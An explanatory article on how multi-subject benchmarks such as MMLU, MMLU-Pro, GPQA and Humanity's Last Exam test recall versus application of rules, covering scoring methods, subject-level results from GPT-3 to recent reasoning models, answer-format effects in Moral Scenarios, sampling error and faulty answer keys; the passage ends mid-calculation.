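# Recalling and applying concepts in multi-subject benchmarks for language models

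## What is the difference between recalling a rule and applying it, and how do benchmarks test each?

Multi-subject benchmarks test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on large sets of exam questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects. The best known is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Some exam questions require recalling a rule, and others require applying it. For example, American schools teach the order of operations in arithmetic with the acronym PEMDAS. Answering "What does PEMDAS stand for?" requires recalling the words parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition and subtraction. Answering "What is (1 + 1) × 2?" requires applying the rule. The parentheses come first, so the answer is 4. Someone who ignored them would multiply first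 and get 3.

The question about the acronym is a *recall question*, which a solver can answer by retrieving a stated fact, definition or rule. The sum is an *application question*, which requires applying a rule or concept to a particular case. Psychologists similarly distinguish *declarative knowledge*, which is knowing that something is so and includes being able to state a rule, from *procedural knowledge*, which is knowing how to do something, such as carrying out the steps a rule prescribes. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) takes this distinction from ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that John Anderson set out in the 1980s. A solver can have one kind of knowledge without the other. In 2020, for example, the language model GPT-3 could recite PEMDAS but did not reliably follow it.

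Most real exam questions require both recalling a rule and applying it. In a college biology sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele (a gene variant that has an effect only in people with two copies). The solver has to find the share of people who carry one copy and stay healthy. This requires the Hardy–Weinberg rule, under which an allele of frequency q appears in two copies in q² of the population and in one copy in 2(1 − q)q. Here q² = 1/400, so q = 1/20, and the share of healthy carriers is 2 × 19/20 × 1/20 = 38/400. A solver who doesn't know the rule will probably get the question wrong. So will one who knows it but makes an algebra mistake, such as forgetting the factor of two, which gives 19/400, one of the wrong options. The benchmark's score does not distinguish between these two errors.

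Application questions need not involve calculation. In a sample question from high school statistics, a student's exam score is at the 90th percentile and everyone then gains five points. A solver who understands percentiles can see that the student stays at the 90th. In one from professional law, a man angry about a noisy party fires a gun through his neighbor's window at the ceiling, and the ricochet kills a guest. To choose between murder, two kinds of manslaughter and a firearms offense, the solver must know the legal definitions and judge which one fits the facts.

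A single subject can include both recall and application questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) cites a question from MMLU's Logical Fallacies subject that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering "appeal to ignorance" requires only recalling the term. Another question in the same subject quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that, since each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone together. Recognizing the fallacy of composition in this argument requires application, unless the solver has already read a textbook that uses it as an example. Whether a question tests recall or application therefore depends partly on what the solver has seen before, which for language models includes a great deal of text.

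Whole subjects can therefore be sorted into recall and application only roughly. Paquin and Jain split MMLU into 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 38 others, on the working hypothesis that the STEM questions demand more procedural reasoning. They concede that college biology, a STEM subject, takes a lot of recall and that formal logic, a non-STEM subject, takes chains of inference. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) instead uses 37 "recall" subjects and 20 "derivable" ones. Its recall subjects include college biology and professional law, so the Hardy–Weinberg problem and the ricochet question both count as recall. *MMLU*, a reference page from the AI research institute Epoch AI, more loosely but probably more fairly describes many of the questions as requiring factual recall, applying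 definitions or light reasoning.

### How MMLU works

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These sources include practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools, and the US Medical Licensing Examination, as well as material for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. The questions cover 57 subjects, some of which are set at a specific level of difficulty. Psychology, for example, has a high school version and a professional one. Every question has four options, one of them correct. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as examples and 1,540 in total for adjusting a model's settings, and kept the rest, at least 100 per subject, for the test. Later studies use 14,042 test questions, of which 13,937 are distinct according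 to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU*.

The model receives one test question at a time, inside a longer text called the prompt. The prompt starts with a line that names the subject, followed by the five example questions, each with its correct letter but no working. The new question, its four options and the word "Answer:" come last. The examples show the model what form its answer should take.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the original MMLU scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities of only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable as the model's answer. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an explainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is the word "Zygote". That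 model still earns the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

Other evaluators have changed this step. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, describe a leaderboard built on Stanford's evaluation software. The model has to write the letter as text because many companies' interfaces do not reveal token probabilities. An early 2023 version of an evaluation program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the option's text. The same model can get different scores on the same questions depending on the method.

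None of the three methods lets the model write out its steps. When Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in full sentences, Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. This makes little difference for a question about what an acronym stands for, but in the Hardy–Weinberg problem the model has to take the square root, subtract and multiply before it writes anything.

### Direct answering, chain of thought and reasoning models

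In *direct answering*, a model gives its answer without writing any steps first. It makes a single pass through a fixed number of processing layers and then produces its letter. Nwadike and colleagues explain that one pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, which may well be enough for (1 + 1) × 2. But a single pass cannot, in general, continue for as long as a problem requires. A *chain of thought*, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, eases this limit. Each step becomes part of the text that the model reads when it produces the next one, so partial results stay available and a harder problem can take more steps. An evaluator can obtain a chain of thought by asking for one or by putting examples with written solutions in the prompt. Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a long chain of thought before answering. Written steps help less when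 the model is missing a fact. Nwadike and colleagues remark of the fallacy question that even a human reader who has never met the term usually cannot derive it from the question.

### Subject scores, chance and averages

A *subject score* is the share of questions in one subject that a model answers correctly. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% on average, which is the benchmark's *chance level*. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 40% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers. The formula is only a rough guide, since a model can also rule out one or two options and choose among the rest.

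The 25% also assumes that the guesses have no pattern. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists how often each letter is correct in each subject. The letters are fairly even over the whole test, where always choosing D would score about 27%, but they can be much less even in single subjects. In high school statistics, D is correct for 102 of the 216 questions, so a model that always chose D would score 47%. Four of the five examples in that subject's prompt also have the answer D, which might encourage a model to keep choosing it.

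An overall score for the 57 subjects can average over questions, which gives larger subjects more weight, or over subjects, which weights them all equally. Professional law has 1,534 test questions, while college chemistry has 100. Law makes up 11% of an average over questions but under 2% of an average over subjects. If a model improved by ten percentage points only in law, its overall score would rise by 1.1 points under the first method and by less than 0.2 under the second.

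Choosing whether to average over questions or subjects also affects the balance between recall and application, so far as the STEM label captures it. The 19 STEM subjects are a third of the subjects but have 22% of the questions, so they count for less in an average over questions than in an average over subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues average over questions, while Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, averaged over subjects. Its staff confirmed this in the *MMLU blog post discussion* opened by the user thomwolf.

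### Later broad tests

Three later benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on this subject, all designed to be harder than MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* from MMLU, which they considered mostly a test of knowledge. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. Then they added problems from a STEM website, from TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem, and from SciBench, whose problems come from college science exams. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, for up to ten options per question, and had experts check the result. The prompt contains five examples with written reasoning. The model being tested writes its own reasoning in the same way, and a program searches the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If the program finds no letter, it picks an option at random.

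GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) covers a narrower range of subjects. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, spending more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Most evaluators use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The questions have four options, as in MMLU, but evaluators commonly let the model write before it answers. Epoch AI, for example, prompts for a chain of thought.

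Humanity's Last Exam differs most from the MMLU format. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors supplied the questions, 41% of which are in mathematics. Only 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options. The rest require a short exact answer, and about 14% of all questions include an image. The model writes its reasoning and then its answer, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the correct one, allowing for differences such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

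| Benchmark | Questions | Coverage | Form of the answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | 57 subjects | One of four letters, direct answering | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 14 disciplines | One of up to ten letters, after a chain of thought | About 11% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Biology, physics, chemistry | One of four letters, commonly after a chain of thought | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Over 100 subjects | Mostly short exact answers, after written reasoning | Below 5% |

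The chance level of MMLU-Pro is not exactly 10% because about 17% of its questions have between three and nine options, as the user ekurtic pointed out in the Hugging Face forum thread *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*. The chance level for Humanity's Last Exam assumes that blind guessing almost never produces a correct exact answer.

These benchmarks do not label their questions as recall or application, and choosing hard questions does not guarantee that they test application. Both small and large models can fail a question simply because it depends on an obscure fact. Humanity's Last Exam barred questions that a quick search could answer, but it accepted precise historical details, trivia and local customs. In one of its sample questions, the solver must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail.

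## Where did GPT-3 do well and badly, and how do subject scores look now?

When Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020, the largest model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. Three smaller versions, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the scores of strong human test-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

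GPT-3 scored highest in US foreign policy, at 69%, and lowest in college chemistry, at 26%. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 59% and about 1%. Nine of GPT-3's ten lowest-scoring subjects were STEM subjects that emphasize mathematics or calculation.

| Subject group | Includes | GPT-3 | GPT-3, corrected for guessing | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | Politics, economics, psychology | 50.4% | 34% | 56.6% |
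| Other | Medicine, business, global facts | 48.8% | 32% | 54.6% |
| Humanities | History, law, philosophy | 40.8% | 21% | 45.6% |
| STEM | Mathematics, physics, biology | 36.7% | 16% | 40.2% |
| All questions | | 43.9% | 25% | 48.9% |

UnifiedQA was a smaller model, with 11 billion parameters, that its developers had trained further on questions and answers. It beat GPT-3 in every group, but its scores put the groups in the same order, so GPT-3 was not the only model that was weak in STEM.

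The groups are only a rough measure of how well a model calculates, since STEM includes anatomy and the social sciences include econometrics. Scores on single subjects show the difficulty with calculation more directly. GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine, 35.0% in college mathematics and 29.9% in elementary mathematics, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as an unusual order in which to learn things. The comparison with medicine is safer than the one between the two mathematics subjects, because college mathematics has only 100 test questions and its five-point lead over elementary mathematics could easily be luck.

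GPT-3 also made mistakes on recall questions, sometimes with high confidence. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it assigned a probability of 97.5% to 23, which is the number of pairs. The correct answer is 46. Many of its other confident mistakes would also have been correct answers to slightly different questions.

### The order-of-operations demonstration

To illustrate GPT-3's trouble with calculation, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it two short texts to continue. Neither was an MMLU question or included answer options. GPT-3 continued "The order of operations or PEMDAS is" with the six correct words in the right order. But it continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3, the result of ignoring the parentheses, instead of 4.

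Many questions in elementary mathematics require applying the order of operations, so a model that can recite the rule but not follow it would lose points there. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that the low scores in calculation-heavy subjects arose "in part because GPT-3 acquires declarative knowledge more readily than procedural knowledge", but their paper does not test this explanation.

The demonstration is very weak evidence because it consists of only one published continuation for each prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues write that GPT-3 "does not consistently apply" the rule, which implies that it sometimes succeeded, but they give no success rate. A single wrong answer also doesn't show why GPT-3 failed. It may have ignored the parentheses, or it may have handled them properly and then got the arithmetic wrong. A better test would use many problems, including some, such as (2 ×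 3) + 1, where ignoring the parentheses makes no difference. If a model got those right and failed mainly on problems like (1 + 1) × 2, the likely cause would be a failure to apply the rule.

The recall half was also easy, because the prompt contained the acronym, which supplies the first letter of every word in the answer. The six words are also only a reminder of the rule, and omit, for example, that multiplication and division have equal rank and go from left to right. GPT-3 showed that it could complete a phrase common in school materials, but not that it could state the rule.

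Hendrycks and colleagues named two exceptions to their conjecture, both verbal subjects with especially low scores. Moral Scenarios tests common moral judgments about everyday situations, in an unusual format with two situations per question. Professional Law mostly requires applying legal rules to cases. The law questions might still fit the conjecture if applying a legal rule counts as procedural knowledge. But then the relevant divide would be between recall and application, and "STEM" would only be a rough stand-in for it.

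### Which subjects gained least from larger models

One response to GPT-3's low scores was to build a bigger model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, December 2021) described DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and scored 60.0% on MMLU. DeepMind also trained smaller models on the same data and for the same number of tokens, so comparing models within this family shows the combined effect of size and the extra computation needed to train a bigger model. All the models answered directly. The table compares Gopher with the 7.1-billion-parameter version in selected subjects.

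| Subject | 7.1 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 27.4% | 83.3% | +55.9 |
| World religions | 30.4% | 84.2% | +53.8 |
| US foreign policy | 38.0% | 81.0% | +43.0 |
| Moral scenarios | 24.1% | 40.2% | +16.1 |
| Professional law | 28.5% | 44.5% | +16.0 |
| College chemistry | 31.0% | 45.0% | +14.0 |
| Elementary mathematics | 26.2% | 33.6% | +7.4 |
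| Global facts | 31.0% | 38.0% | +7.0 |
| High school statistics | 47.2% | 50.0% | +2.8 |
| High school mathematics | 23.0% | 23.7% | +0.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 28.0% | 25.0% | −3.0 |

Seven of the 57 subjects gained less than ten points. Six of these were abstract algebra, elementary and high school mathematics, high school statistics, high school physics and machine learning. The seventh was global facts, which covers topics such as poverty rates in different countries over time and involves almost no calculation. A model forty times larger still could not recall most of these figures.

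Gopher scored 50.0% in high school statistics, only 2.8 points more than the smaller model, but this gain may understate how much more it knows about the subject. Always choosing D would earn 47.2%, exactly what the smaller model scored, so that model may have reached its score without using any knowledge of statistics.

Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, and that larger models were unlikely to "spontaneously understand" abstract algebra and high school mathematics. Models have since become very good at both subjects, but this doesn't refute those conclusions, because developers changed much more than size, including training models to reason in writing before they answer.

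Among small models that answer directly, something like the old pattern of strong and weak subjects lasted for years. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the MMLU answers of 4,272 models from an archived version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. The median model had 7 billion parameters, and about 98% were community variants of a fairly small number of original models. More than half of the models chose the correct answer to every question in marketing and in high school government and politics, taking each question separately. For most questions in high school mathematics and abstract algebra, more than half chose a wrong answer.

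Scale also predicts accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports R², the share of the variation in each subject's accuracy that its predictions capture. R² is 0.99 for high school psychology, but only 0.44 for college physics, 0.40 for college chemistry and 0.24 for global facts. Noise probably explains part of this gap, since the three poorly predicted subjects have only about 100 questions each. But computer security also has about 100, and its R² is 0.97.

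### Subject scores in 2025 and 2026

Models that reason in writing no longer score lowest on MMLU's calculation subjects. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes subject scores for QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. With written reasoning, it scored 96% in elementary mathematics, 90% in high school mathematics, 86% in college physics, and 83% in both college mathematics and abstract algebra. It scored 58% in professional law. When it answered directly, it scored 66% in high school mathematics and 60% in law, so the new ranking of subjects depends heavily on written reasoning.

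Alibaba's later Qwen3-32B has a similar profile. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested it under several settings, and its score in college mathematics ranged from 76.0% to 86.0%. Its best score in professional law was 64.7%. In moral scenarios it scored 73.0% under one setting and below 60% under the others. These scores are much higher than those of GPT-3 and Gopher, but law and moral scenarios, the two verbal exceptions from 2020, are still well below most other subjects.

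Scores in global facts are lower still. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), which used a multilingual version of MMLU, Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 58.0% in global facts on the English questions, compared with 92.7% in US history and 89.5% in world history, so the model is not weak at recall in general. All the models listed there scored between 55% and 65% in global facts. Qwen3-32B got 55.0% without reasoning and 56.0% with it, too small a difference to be meaningful on about 100 questions. A plausible explanation for the low scores is that exact statistics appear less often in training text than the causes of the American Civil War do, and a model that hasn't learned a figure usually can't work it out.

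Whether the lowest-scoring subjects are now recall subjects depends on how subjects are classified. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* lists global facts, professional law and moral scenarios as recall subjects, and on that classification the 2020 pattern has reversed. But a law question about a particular shooting or contract is an application question in the sense used here, so a fairer description is that models have caught up on calculation but not as much on law.

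MMLU-Pro, where models write out their reasoning and usually choose among ten options, shows the same shift. The first column below comes from the original 2024 results, reprinted in *Reinforcement Inference* (2026). The second comes from *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to combine many answers to the same question.

| MMLU-Pro subject | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) |
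|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.8% | 93.5% |
| Engineering | 48.7% | 68.8% |
| Law | 50.8% | 54.4% |

The two models differ in too many ways for the columns to measure progress exactly. GPT-OSS-120B is about 20 points ahead in mathematics and engineering but less than four points ahead in law. Its engineering score is closer to its history score (66.2%) than to its mathematics score, so subjects that rely on calculation have not all caught up equally.

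Results are more mixed on tests outside the MMLU family. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) used Brazilian university entrance exams, on which the tested models averaged 93.9% in human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics. Reasoning models nearly closed that gap, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 93.8% in mathematics and DeepSeek Reasoner 93.7%. But mathematics still came last in *BLUEX v2* (2026), in which models write open-ended answers to Brazilian entrance questions. The average scores across 21 models, out of ten, were 7.29 in mathematics, 7.42 in physics, 7.70 in chemistry, 8.22 in biology and 8.52 in philosophy.

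*BLUEX v2* attributes the low end of this range to the known difficulty of symbolic reasoning and solving equations. The lack of answer options may also contribute, because a model can't notice that its result isn't listed and try again. Graders may also give partial credit more readily to a decent philosophy essay than to a wrong number. The average over 21 models is a poor guide to how well the best of them perform.

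Chemistry, where GPT-3 had its worst result, is now one of the weaker subjects for models in one benchmark and the strongest in another. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) gave school exams in four subjects to models that can read images as well as text, and all of them did worse in chemistry and biology than in mathematics and physics. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science, models did best in chemistry on both olympiad-style questions and research tasks. The differences between subjects were modest, and the kind of task mattered far more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks.

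### Tests that are too easy to separate subjects

As scores approach 100%, the differences between subjects have to shrink, even if the underlying abilities remain unequal. Faulty questions also lower the practical maximum slightly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 2% of MMLU's mathematics questions invalid. QwQ's 96% in elementary mathematics is therefore about as high as the test can usefully measure.

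The strongest models have saturated MMLU-Pro, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, no longer runs it on new releases. On the company's final list, dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 92.38%, and seven models score above 90%. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, has removed MMLU-Pro from its overall index, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*.

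A model can have a high average and still be weak in one subject. Vals AI averages the 14 subject scores with equal weight, so Claude Fable 5.1 could get its overall 92.38% by scoring 95% in thirteen subjects and only 58% in the fourteenth. We therefore can't tell from the overall scores whether the leading models have the same trouble with law as GPT-OSS-120B, which ranks 100th of the 138 entries on this list.

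GPQA Diamond is now too easy for comparing performance across the sciences. *Theoria* (2026) reports a system that correctly answered 59 of 65 sampled questions (90.8%). The sample covered 11 branches of physics, chemistry and biology, so there was only about one error for every two branches. At the same rate, the system would make only about 18 errors across the three sciences on all 198 questions.

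School science has the same problem. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) sorts its questions into recall, conceptual and applied types within each topic. On energy, models answered 99% of the recall questions correctly, 93% of the applied ones and 91% of the conceptual ones. On matter, they scored 93% on all three types. On forces and motion, they scored 97% on both recall and applied questions. The benchmark classes 90% of the recall questions on energy as trivial, along with at least half of the questions of every type in these three topics. With so few hard questions, it can show that any remaining gap between question types is small at this level, but it provides little evidence about whether the gap persists on harder material.

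Humanity's Last Exam contains harder questions, but their quality varies too much by subject for a fair comparison. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic check of the exam, found more than 92% of the problem statements valid in mathematics and in biology and medicine. The figure was 30.0% in physics and between 22% and 27% in engineering and in the humanities and social sciences. In these lower-scoring subjects, the checkers mostly could not determine whether an item was sound. In mathematics they often could, and they judged 36.8% of the official answers invalid, so a model could lose many points there for correct answers.

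## How much can one subject score tell us?

Wrong official answers are one reason a subject score can mislead. The score also depends on the format of the questions, how many there are and what share of them require recall.

### Answer format in Moral Scenarios

Each question in Moral Scenarios, one of GPT-3's weak verbal subjects, describes two everyday situations and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly morally wrong, by ordinary American standards as of 2020. Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, give an example that pairs "I drive very fast when I'm on a racetrack" with "I drive very fast when I'm in the suburbs". Each option pairs a judgment of the first situation with a judgment of the second. The table shows what the four pairs mean:

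| Option | Where driving very fast is clearly wrong |
|---|---|
| A | In both places |
| B | Only on the racetrack |
| C | Only in the suburbs |
| D | In neither place |

The correct answer is C. To reach it, a model has to judge both situations, keep the judgments in the right order and find the letter for that pair. When it answers directly, it has to do all of this before it writes anything. A model could therefore judge both situations correctly and still choose the wrong letter.

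Hendrycks and colleagues took the low scores as evidence that models were bad at modeling human approval and disapproval. In 2023 Corey Morris, who had built an online tool for comparing open models, tested whether the question format was the cause instead. He split each question into two yes-or-no questions, each about one scenario, and accuracy was 37% higher than on the original questions.

Part of that gain would appear even if the model had no trouble with the answer options. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but only a quarter of the original ones. Judging two scenarios correctly is also harder than judging one. If a model judges 80% of single scenarios correctly and its errors are independent, it gets both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, so its accuracy is 25% higher on single scenarios than on pairs.

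Morris's other tests are more informative because they kept both scenarios in one question. When GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer with a short statement about each scenario instead of a letter, it did as well as on single scenarios. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, regained 63% of the accuracy it had lost. Morris then restored the letter answers but had the models judge each scenario before choosing a letter, and accuracy fell only slightly. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the answer format. But these tests covered only two models and a small sample. If Morris scored the short statements one scenario at a time, the arithmetic also explains part of this gain.

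The original format can also put models in the wrong order. Among models with 13 billion parameters, those with higher scores on the original questions did slightly worse on single scenarios. Stable-Platypus2 was the best model of this size on the original questions, and Firefly-Ziya-13B scored below chance on them, but Firefly-Ziya-13B did narrowly better on single scenarios. Morris concluded that the structure of the answer choices, not moral judgment, explained the differences in score. *Remove or modify section related to MMLU's moral scenarios task* proposes removing or changing the tool's section on the subject.

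The difference between the two formats reportedly disappeared with GPT-4, but not with every later model. In a follow-up comment, Morris reported that it was still large in three of Google's smaller models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. It was mostly gone in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a moderate difference returned when Morris turned off the model's reasoning. We would expect this if matching two judgments to a letter takes extra steps.

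Asking for written steps doesn't always help, however. Ma and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on Moral Scenarios with several prompts. With no examples, it scored 57.1% when it answered directly and 53.2% when prompted to think step by step. Five examples without reasoning raised its score to 68.0%, and five with written reasoning raised it to 75.3%. The best result, 80.5%, came from combining a majority vote over five answers with examples whose reasoning covered how a judgment would change if the situation were different. The examples may have taught the model how to use the format or how strictly to judge, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. One model's score in one subject varied by more than 20 points with the prompt.

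MMLU has a second ethics subject, Moral Disputes, which covers topics such as free speech, addiction and the death penalty, and whose questions have ordinary answer options. The table compares six open models with 70 billion parameters each, using scores from Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* and *MMLU Moral Disputes*.

| Model | Moral Disputes | Moral Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| qCammel-70-x | 80.3% | 56.1% |
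| Llama-2-70b-instruct-v2 | 78.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama-2-70b-instruct | 77.7% | 59.3% |
| llama2_70b_chat_uncensored | 77.2% | 41.3% |
| GodziLLa2-70B | 75.4% | 63.1% |
| WizardLM-70B | 72.8% | 29.8% |

The six models are within eight points of each other in Moral Disputes but 33 points apart in Moral Scenarios, where WizardLM-70B is close to chance. Models that do well on questions about ethical debates are unlikely to differ this much in recognizing simple wrongs such as speeding in the suburbs, so the question format may explain the wider gap. The comparison can't prove this, because the two subjects also differ in content.

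The official answers in Moral Scenarios are another source of doubt. The scenarios come from the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and several of the same colleagues presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Crowd workers labeled them, and the benchmark uses only scenarios on which at least four out of five people agreed. To check for cultural differences, ten workers in India relabeled each short test example, and their majority vote matched the American label 93.9% of the time. At that rate, even a careful group's majority vote would match both labels in only about 88% of pairs of scenarios.

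People sometimes miss such labels because they read the situation differently. *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) gives the example "I tossed my mother's book onto the bed", which is labeled "not wrong". One person called it wrong, reasoning that people should treat others' things with respect. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the models' mistakes. About 60% of the best system's errors were on scenarios where no one had disagreed with the label.

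In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, criticize the dataset more harshly. They relabeled 100 items from each of the three parts of ETHICS that are about moral theories. They disagreed with 19% of the labels on utilitarianism. They also found that 18% of the items on deontology, the theory of moral duties, could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible, without any ethics. This is only indirect evidence about Moral Scenarios, which resembles a different part of the dataset, the one on everyday moral judgments.

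### Sampling error

A model can also get a high or low score because of which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. What evaluators want to know is the model's accuracy on the larger set. The *standard error* is the typical distance between that accuracy and the score on the sample. For a score s on n questions, each either right or wrong, it is

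SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A difference of less than about twice this standard error could easily be due to chance.

GPT-3 scored higher in college medicine and college mathematics than in elementary mathematics, which makes a good case to check. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of test questions in each subject. With these counts, GPT-3's published percentages convert to whole numbers of correct answers, which suggests that the counts are right.

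| Subject | Correct answers | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| College medicine | 82 of 173 | 47.4% | 3.8 points |
| College mathematics | 35 of 100 | 35.0% | 4.8 points |
| Elementary mathematics | 113 of 378 | 29.9% | 2.4 points |

The two mathematics scores differ by 5.1 points, with a standard error of √(4.8² + 2.4²), or about 5.3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −5 to +16 points. GPT-3 may have been better at college mathematics, equally good at both, or somewhat better at elementary mathematics. Each subject would need roughly 650 questions for a 5.1-point difference to equal two standard errors.

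GPT-3 scored 17.5 points higher on college medicine than on elementary mathematics, with a standard error of 4.5 points. A difference of almost four standard errors would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the two subjects had been chosen in advance. But Hendrycks and colleagues probably noticed this pair after seeing the results, and 57 subjects make 1,596 pairs, so some large differences would occur by chance. Chance cannot explain the overall unevenness of GPT-3's scores, however. Its best and worst subjects, US foreign policy and college chemistry, have 100 questions each and are 43 points apart, which is nearly seven standard errors.

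Comparing two models in the same subject can be more precise, because both answer the same questions. If the models tend to miss the same questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference question by question. Suppose two models score 80% and 85% on 100 questions. If an evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 3.8 points, which is still too large for a five-point difference to be convincing.

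Evaluators can also reduce the error without writing more questions. When the model answers directly, they can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter, instead of marking it right or wrong. If these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error on 100 questions would fall from 5.0 to 2.9 points, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions. However, the score would no longer be the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the method doesn't work when the model writes a chain of thought first.

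### Wrong answer keys

More questions reduce sampling error but don't help if the official answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Some are unclear, and some have no correct option or more than one. An estimated 1.42% of all questions have a *wrong key*, meaning that the benchmark marks the wrong option as correct.

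The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. Many of the wrong answer keys in virology belong to fairly easy questions, such as one on the description of a pandemic, and probably come from errors in copying a textbook's online quizzes. In college chemistry, some questions ran over several lines in the source, and the copying turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D.

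The next table shows four of the worst subjects. The last two columns give the average score of ten leading models from 2023 and 2024, first on all the questions and then only on those without faults.

| Subject | Faulty, of 100 checked | Wrong key, of 100 checked | Average score, all questions | Average score, sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 58% | 91% |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 89% | 97% |
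| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 59% | 71% |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 69% | 69% |

These models appear weak in virology only when the faulty questions are included. Removing faulty questions raises their college chemistry scores a lot, but those scores remain fairly low. Their professional law scores don't change at all, so faulty questions are a poor explanation for their trouble with law.

Wrong keys do much less damage to a score near chance. Suppose a model knows or guesses the true answer to a share a of college chemistry questions and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. On the 21 questions with a wrong key, it earns a point only when it happens to pick the particular wrong option that the benchmark rewards. Its expected score is

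0.79a + 0.21 × (1 − a)/3 = 0.07 + 0.72a.

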